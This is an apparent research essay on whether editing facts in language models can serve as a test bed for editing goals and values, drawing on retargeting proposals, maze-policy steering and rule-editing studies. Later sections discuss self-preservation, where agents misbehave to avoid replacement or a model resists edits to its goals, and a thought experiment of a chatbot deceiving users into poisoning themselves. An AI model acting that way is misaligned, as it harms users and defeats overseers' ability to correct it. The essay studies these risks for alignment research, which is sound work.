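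Each claim can be true without the others. A test bed can be useful without working like the thing it stands for. Crash-test dummies have no organs, yet carmakers use them to find out which seat belts protect people. A network might store goals and facts in the same kind of layer, but tests on facts could still mislead researchers if a method relied on something that goals lack, such as a fixed name. And a model with good goals might misbehave only because it has a false belief about what its users want, in which case correcting that belief would align it, however it stored its goals.

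### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they are used differently. If the man's list includes butter but he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his record. A belief is like the detective's list, which should match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list, which the shopper tries to make the world match.

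Decision theory keeps the two apart in its formula for the expected utility of an action a:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes s. P represents the agent's beliefs about what each action would lead to, and U represents how much the agent wants each outcome. Suppose two walkers both believe that a path leads to death caps, which are deadly mushrooms. They have the same P but a different U, so one turns back while the other, who collects specimens, walks faster.

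A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show whether a belief or a goal has changed. A mushroom collector who stops taking a particular path may have heard that the mushrooms there are gone, or may have lost interest in collecting. The same ambiguity arises whenever an edit changes what a model does.

The distinction between P and U can apply to how a language model's internal states work even if the model has no separate tables for them. A state functions as a belief if evidence changes it, and as a goal if the model's behaviour keeps adjusting to bring about what the state represents.

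A statement about values can also be a belief about the world. Someone can know that most people disapprove of cheating and cheat anyway. *CounterMoral* edited moral sentences, but a model could complete all of them in the new way without cheating any more or less often. Similarly, the 2026 ICML study found that documents changed what models said about factory farming but not what they did in later tasks.

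### The argument for starting with facts

The argument for using facts as a test bed starts with convenience. A fact can be written as a subject-relation-object triple with a known right answer, so researchers can make thousands of edits and score them automatically. Belief revision complicates the scoring, because nobody can say exactly what else should change if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the edited sentence itself still has an agreed answer. A value such as "be honest" is harder to test because it has no fixed wording and no short completion to check.

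The next premise is that a model's goals, if it has any, are in the same network as its facts. They must then depend on the same weights and affect behaviour through the same residual stream. A rank-one change to a weight matrix can add any direction to that stream, whether it makes the model more likely to say "Rome" or to flatter the user. This is a good reason to expect editing tools to be usable on goals, but a weaker reason to expect them to work as well as they do on facts, since the network also contains grammar and arithmetic, which may each need different treatment.

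The last and most ambitious premise is that if a model decides what to do using an internal representation of its goal, then rewriting that representation should redirect its behaviour, just as rewriting the tower's location redirects its answers. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) bases a proposal called "Just Retarget the Search" on this premise.

### Retargeting a search

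Under the proposal, engineers would find the AI's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and the internal process that searches for good plans. They would then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

Wentworth assumes that the AI will form a concept close enough to the human one for engineers to use, and that it has a general-purpose search that can work towards many different goals. If both assumptions hold, the method removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. It does not solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal.

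He also lists complications. Engineers would probably have to write the target in the AI's own system of concepts, because no single existing concept would match it. They might need to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a bad goal could take hold. Some targets may be hard to express, and he guesses that "user intention" would be easier than "human values". He would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

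The main objection in the comments on his post was that trained models may not search in this way. One commenter argued that search is slow compared with rules of thumb. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, but then most of the intelligence lies in how it generated them. If it learned to generate plans for its old goal, giving it a new way to choose among them will not help much.

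A\* search, a standard method for finding short paths, makes the disagreement concrete. At each stage it explores the position n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. A good estimate lets the program skip most of the possible paths. In a maze, h can be the straight-line distance to the target. If an engineer moves the target, the program can calculate the new distances immediately.

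Changing only the goal would work less well in chess. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that relies on specialised estimates of who is winning. If someone wanted it to have as many pawns as possible instead, neither those estimates nor its tables of solved endgames would help, so it would need a new h as well as a new goal.

Wentworth replied that a general method can generate estimates for new goals. In the maze problem, for instance, ignoring the walls gives straight-line distance as an estimate, and dropping constraints works for many other problems too. He also cited a colleague whose job had included building a prototype office, shipping books abroad by Christmas and making April Fools' jokes. The colleague must have been able to apply the same planning ability to very different goals. But Wentworth conceded that people mostly act out of habit and seldom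 use this ability. His critic accepted that a model could be built this way but still expected real ones to depend more on the tasks they were trained for.

Goal edits could have the same problem with ripple effects as fact edits. A fact edit can change a tower's location in a model's answers but leave the model unable to identify the country a visitor must travel to. A goal edit could change the target but leave habits, subgoals and estimates that serve the old one. If so, the methods to try on goals would be those that handle ripple effects well, and success on a single sentence would be a poor guide to which methods work.

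### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

Researchers have used a small network to test whether rewriting a represented goal redirects behaviour. The network moves a mouse through mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

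In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) investigated what goals the network had acquired. The 3.5-million-parameter network has no memory, so it chooses each move only from the current picture of the maze. They first tried to predict its choices in mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. A regression on four distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 83.3% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after controlling for walking distance.

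They then found eleven channels, about halfway through the network, that track the cheese's position. (A channel is a grid of activations, each corresponding roughly to a part of the maze.) Replacing these activations with ones from another maze hardly affected the mouse's behaviour if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but changed it considerably if the cheese was somewhere else. This shows that the network uses the information these channels carry about where the cheese is.

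An earlier post on the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that changing one activation out of 32,768 could draw the mouse to a chosen square. This worked reliably when the square was in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. In later tests by Turner and colleagues, changing all the cheese channels succeeded more often than changing only the most effective ones, and changing a single channel succeeded least often. The network represented the goal redundantly across several channels, and the edits gave only partial control over its behaviour.

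The channels track the cheese's location, so they have the same direction of fit as the detective's list. Editing them may therefore give the mouse a false belief about where the cheese is while leaving its desire for cheese unchanged. On that reading, the researchers edited a fact, replacing (cheese, is located at, square A) with (cheese, is located at, square B). Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese, made the mouse ignore the cheese. A reader pointed out that erasing the cheese from the picture would have had the same effect, so the network may just have stopped detecting it.

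One of the researchers replied that a motive must consist of simple operations somewhere, and that "wanting cheese" in this network is a circuit that draws the mouse to wherever the cheese appears to be. The reader accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable system, whose plans would depend on its beliefs in complicated ways. The researcher agreed and did not think it practical to retarget a highly capable AI this way.

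If an animal went to the square, one could try to find out why by watching what it did there. If it falsely believed the square had cheese, it should find none and look elsewhere, but if it wanted to be on the square itself, it should stay. This test doesn't work on the maze network because the network has no memory of having looked, and the researcher reapplies the edit at every step, so the false signal is still there when the mouse arrives.

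Turner found that adding a second vector, the "top right vector", drew the mouse to the top-right corner in a range of mazes, and that he could combine it with the cheese vector to adjust both tendencies, within limits. This vector comes closer to a motive, because the corner need not contain anything for the network to detect. But the cheese had always been near that corner in training, so the network might have been treating the corner as a likely place for cheese.

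Later work has changed how language models behave without isolating a goal. Persona vectors shift traits such as flattery, but nobody derived them from a goal used in planning. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues with o3 is good evidence that beliefs and motives can be separate in a large model, but it does not show where the motive is or whether anyone could rewrite it.

### What concept neurons would contribute

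The first step of retargeting, finding the right concept, would be much easier if individual neurons stood for recognisable concepts, so the 2026 dispute over neurons has some relevance to alignment. Cammarata wrote that "the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than I'd feared", because researchers can study a network's neurons without first training a second model to untangle them. One of his main examples is a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it was detecting a V shape that the two share.

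Other researchers were much less impressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. He still thought the findings should give the AI safety community some hope.

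Nanda's reaction fits his team's change of direction. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measures progress by experiment. By that standard, a readable neuron matters if it helps someone change or monitor a model's behaviour.

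Readable neurons would still give engineers only part of what they need to retarget a model. The concept of Paris can occur in a belief, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or in a goal, such as getting to Paris. A neuron for dishonesty might be active when a model reads about a fraud, suspects one, or is about to commit one. Engineers would also have to find what makes a concept function as a goal, which a neuron's label does not include. A readable neuron could help with the more modest aim of catching the model's plans before it acts, even if the model has no central search to retarget.

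### Erasing everything about poisonous mushrooms

A thought experiment from 2023 illustrates the case against the alignment claim. A developer doesn't want a chatbot to help anyone find poisonous mushrooms, so they decide to remove all its information about them. They list the species with their Latin names, such as the death cap (*Amanita phalloides*), and collect every fact about their habitats and locations. An editing method then replaces the object of each triple with a random word of the same type, so the chatbot might now place the death cap in an unrelated habitat. Suppose every edit works perfectly and nothing else changes.

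If the chatbot had been trying to get people poisoned, it could still try without knowing where death caps grow. It might exaggerate the health benefits of wild mushrooms and play down the precautions. It could tell a user who distrusts the government that the authorities wiped out all the poisonous species long ago and that the food industry hides this to discourage foraging.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a harmful model assigns a utility of 1 to poisoning a user, and a careful model assigns −1. Both put the probability of a poisoning at 60% if they give directions to a patch of death caps, 20% if they praise foraging, and zero if they refuse. The harmful model therefore gives directions, and the careful one refuses. After the edits, both put the probability at only 5% for any directions they could give. The harmful model switches to praising foraging, which has an expected utility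 of 0.2, and the careful model still refuses. The edits changed both models' probabilities, P, but not their utilities, U.

The model can also regain the missing facts. A user may mention that some mushrooms are poisonous, or paste in a field guide. A capable model could ask a cooperative user for the information it lacks. The developer would probably also have missed some facts, and a single unedited link might be enough for the model to recover others. For an aim more complicated than poisoning, even deciding which facts were relevant would be hard.

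The thought experiment is a convincing argument that removing facts does not remove an aim, but it applies only if the model has a harmful aim to begin with. If the danger comes instead from a user with bad intentions, and the model only answers questions, removing the answers does reduce the risk, provided they stay removed. This is the purpose of unlearning, which makes a model less able to do harm but does not improve its values. Deeb and Roger showed how hard it is to make the removal last.

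Despite this objection, editing facts could still serve as a test bed for methods of changing goals. A method developed on facts about mushrooms might also work on the aim of poisoning people, even though editing those facts would not remove the aim. The same 2023 argument ended with a call for more research on editing, extended to actions and goals and tested on models acting in text-based games. Whether work on facts prepares researchers for this depends on how similar editing facts is to editing actions and goals.

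### Rules and policies

A value has to apply across many situations, which makes it more like a rule than a single fact. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) edited 200 rules of mathematics and physics, each in three forms. One edit changed the geometric mean of two numbers from √(a × b) to √(a + b). The model then had to give the new formula, describe it in words as the square root of the sum, and apply it to 16 and 9 to get 5.

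They ran causal tracing separately on each form. In GPT-J, restoring the state at the last subject token had the strongest effect in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13–15 for numerical examples. Two Qwen models showed nearly the same pattern, with peaks in layers 3–5 and 12–14. In Llama 3 8B the peaks were closer together, in layers 7–9 and 15–16.

Their method, DMLE, is a version of MEMIT that changes the early layers for the formula and description, and separately changes the middle layers for the example. Averaged over the four models, it scored 13.91 percentage points higher than the strongest competing method on applying the rule to numbers, and 50.19 points higher on getting all three forms consistently right. On ordinary measures such as efficacy, it was competitive in three models but weaker than some other methods in Llama.

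Much of the gain could come from DMLE being designed to change all three forms together, while the rival methods edited each one independently, so it does not prove that the traces identified the right layers. The middle-layer peak might also reflect the arithmetic in the examples rather than where the rule is stored. The result is still a concern for editing values, because DMLE had to insert the worked example as well as the formula, so the model was apparently not deriving one from the other. A model edited to accept "keep your promises" might similarly need separate edits to explain the principle and to act on it.

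Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, compared facts with four other kinds of learning directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, either in all 32 layers or in only eight early, middle or late ones. The model learned new words for existing concepts, facts, policies (take a certain action in a certain context), causal rules and multi-step procedures. For each kind they wrote 25 items and first worked out how many training examples the model needed, so that harder tasks would not look like badly placed ones. The table shows accuracy on new and reworded questions about what the model had learned:

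| Kind of learning | All layers trained | Eight layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 99.7% | 97.2% (early) |
| Fact | 89.6% | 52.1% (late) |
| Policy | 94.0% | 93.1% (late) |
| Causal rule | 100.0% | 98.5% (middle) |
| Procedure | 82.7% | 75.6% (middle) |

Confining training to one region hurt the learning of facts by far the most. This is surprising because fact editing began with the idea that facts are local. Of the three regions, the late layers worked best for facts, while ROME works well in the early and middle layers. The two methods differ too much for these results to contradict each other, but the results are another sign that the best place to make a change depends on the method as well as on what the model is learning.

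The policy results are the most relevant to goals. Late layers were best for learning the action, by 5.1 points over the middle ones. Middle layers were better for learning when not to act, and a model trained there correctly withheld the action in 85.8% of cases where it did not apply, 21.6 points more than with late layers. This advantage appeared in all five model families that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested. The counterpart in fact editing is specificity, but the condition there is usually just whether the prompt names the subject, while a policy such as "warn the user if the plan is dangerous" requires a judgement about the situation.

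These differences are only weak evidence against the storage claim. Edits at random sites have shown that the site where an edit works need not store anything, and Ramnauth and Scassellati reject the idea that each kind of learning has its own module. The variation between models may matter more for the test-bed claim. The choice of model explained 34.2% of the variation in their results, and the kind of learning explained 25.0%. A technique tuned on facts in Llama may therefore need retuning for facts in Gemma, even before anyone tries it on a policy.

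### Scoring a value, and resistance to edits

A program can check a fact edit by testing whether the model answers "Rome". Edits to values have no agreed set of correct answers. For example, people will disagree about whether a model edited to care more about honesty should tell a dying patient an unwelcome truth. In benchmarks for moral edits, such cases are scored against labels chosen by the people who built the benchmark.

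The problem is less severe for goals, because a goal can be specific. Anyone can check whether the mouse reached the chosen square. Developers can also score a model against a written standard, such as a constitution, without deciding whether the standard is correct. This would measure whether the edit did what they intended, which is all that efficacy measures for facts. But they lack an equivalent of the Louvre prompt, a large set of situations in which everyone agrees that the behaviour should stay the same.

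A capable model might also detect an edit. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still has many other facts that point to Paris, and it will soon find more if it can search the web. The evidence so far is mixed. Models edited to hold an isolated false fact sometimes corrected themselves mid-answer, but models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to the false claim even after researchers told them about the training.

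Evidence about the world cannot expose a changed goal in the same way, since a goal is not a description that could turn out to be false, though it could conflict with the model's other goals. A system that understands that an edit would replace one of its goals also has a reason to prevent the edit, because afterwards it would no longer work towards that goal. Current models sometimes act on similar reasons. Before their training on principles, the Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested as email agents often misbehaved to avoid being replaced. A model has no comparable reason to protect its belief that the tower is in Paris, so no benchmark of isolated facts can measure this kind of resistance.

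### Putting the test bed to the test

If facts are a good test bed, methods that rank higher on facts should also rank higher on behaviour. Researchers could check this by applying the same methods to both in the same model and comparing the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods, and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For example, suppose that of five methods, the one that ranks first on facts drops to fourth on behaviour, and the next three each move up one place. Then Σd² = 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4.

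Five methods would be too few to establish much. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those match a given ranking exactly or differ from it by swapping two adjacent methods, so agreement that close would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Any looser agreement would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A convincing study would need more methods, or several models and behaviours.

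The evidence suggests that whether factual recall can stand in for goals and values depends on the fact test. ROME does extremely well on efficacy, but on moral judgements it fell far behind LoRA when the action was reworded. Steering would fail a specificity test for facts, yet it is among the better ways to change a trait. A poor score on facts therefore does not rule a method out for goals.

Tests that require a model to use a fact may be more informative. Putting a new fact in the prompt handled ripple effects better than ROME did, and prompting also steered behaviour well in AxBench. Training on varied documents gave models deeper beliefs than AlphaEdit did, and training on documents has also changed behaviour in some experiments. These results come from different models and tasks, and they include failures. In one failure, the Llama model passed tests of belief about reward hacking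 but did not generalise from its later training in the way that belief should have caused.

Ramnauth and Scassellati's results allow a small version of the ranking test that compares regions of the network instead of methods. The late layers were best for facts, and they were also better for teaching a model the action in a policy. But choosing them would have lost 21.6 points on teaching the model when not to act. In this case, performance on facts predicted how easily the model learned a behaviour but not how well it controlled that behaviour.

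A stricter test would give every method the same amount of data and computing time, since more of either may help with facts and behaviour alike and so produce a misleading correlation between them. Researchers should also fix every setting using facts alone before they try a method on behaviour, because tuning it on both would hide the failures they are looking for. The behavioural tests could use text-based games in which an agent can gain by deceiving or harming others, including some scenes where it learns that its developers plan to change its goals.
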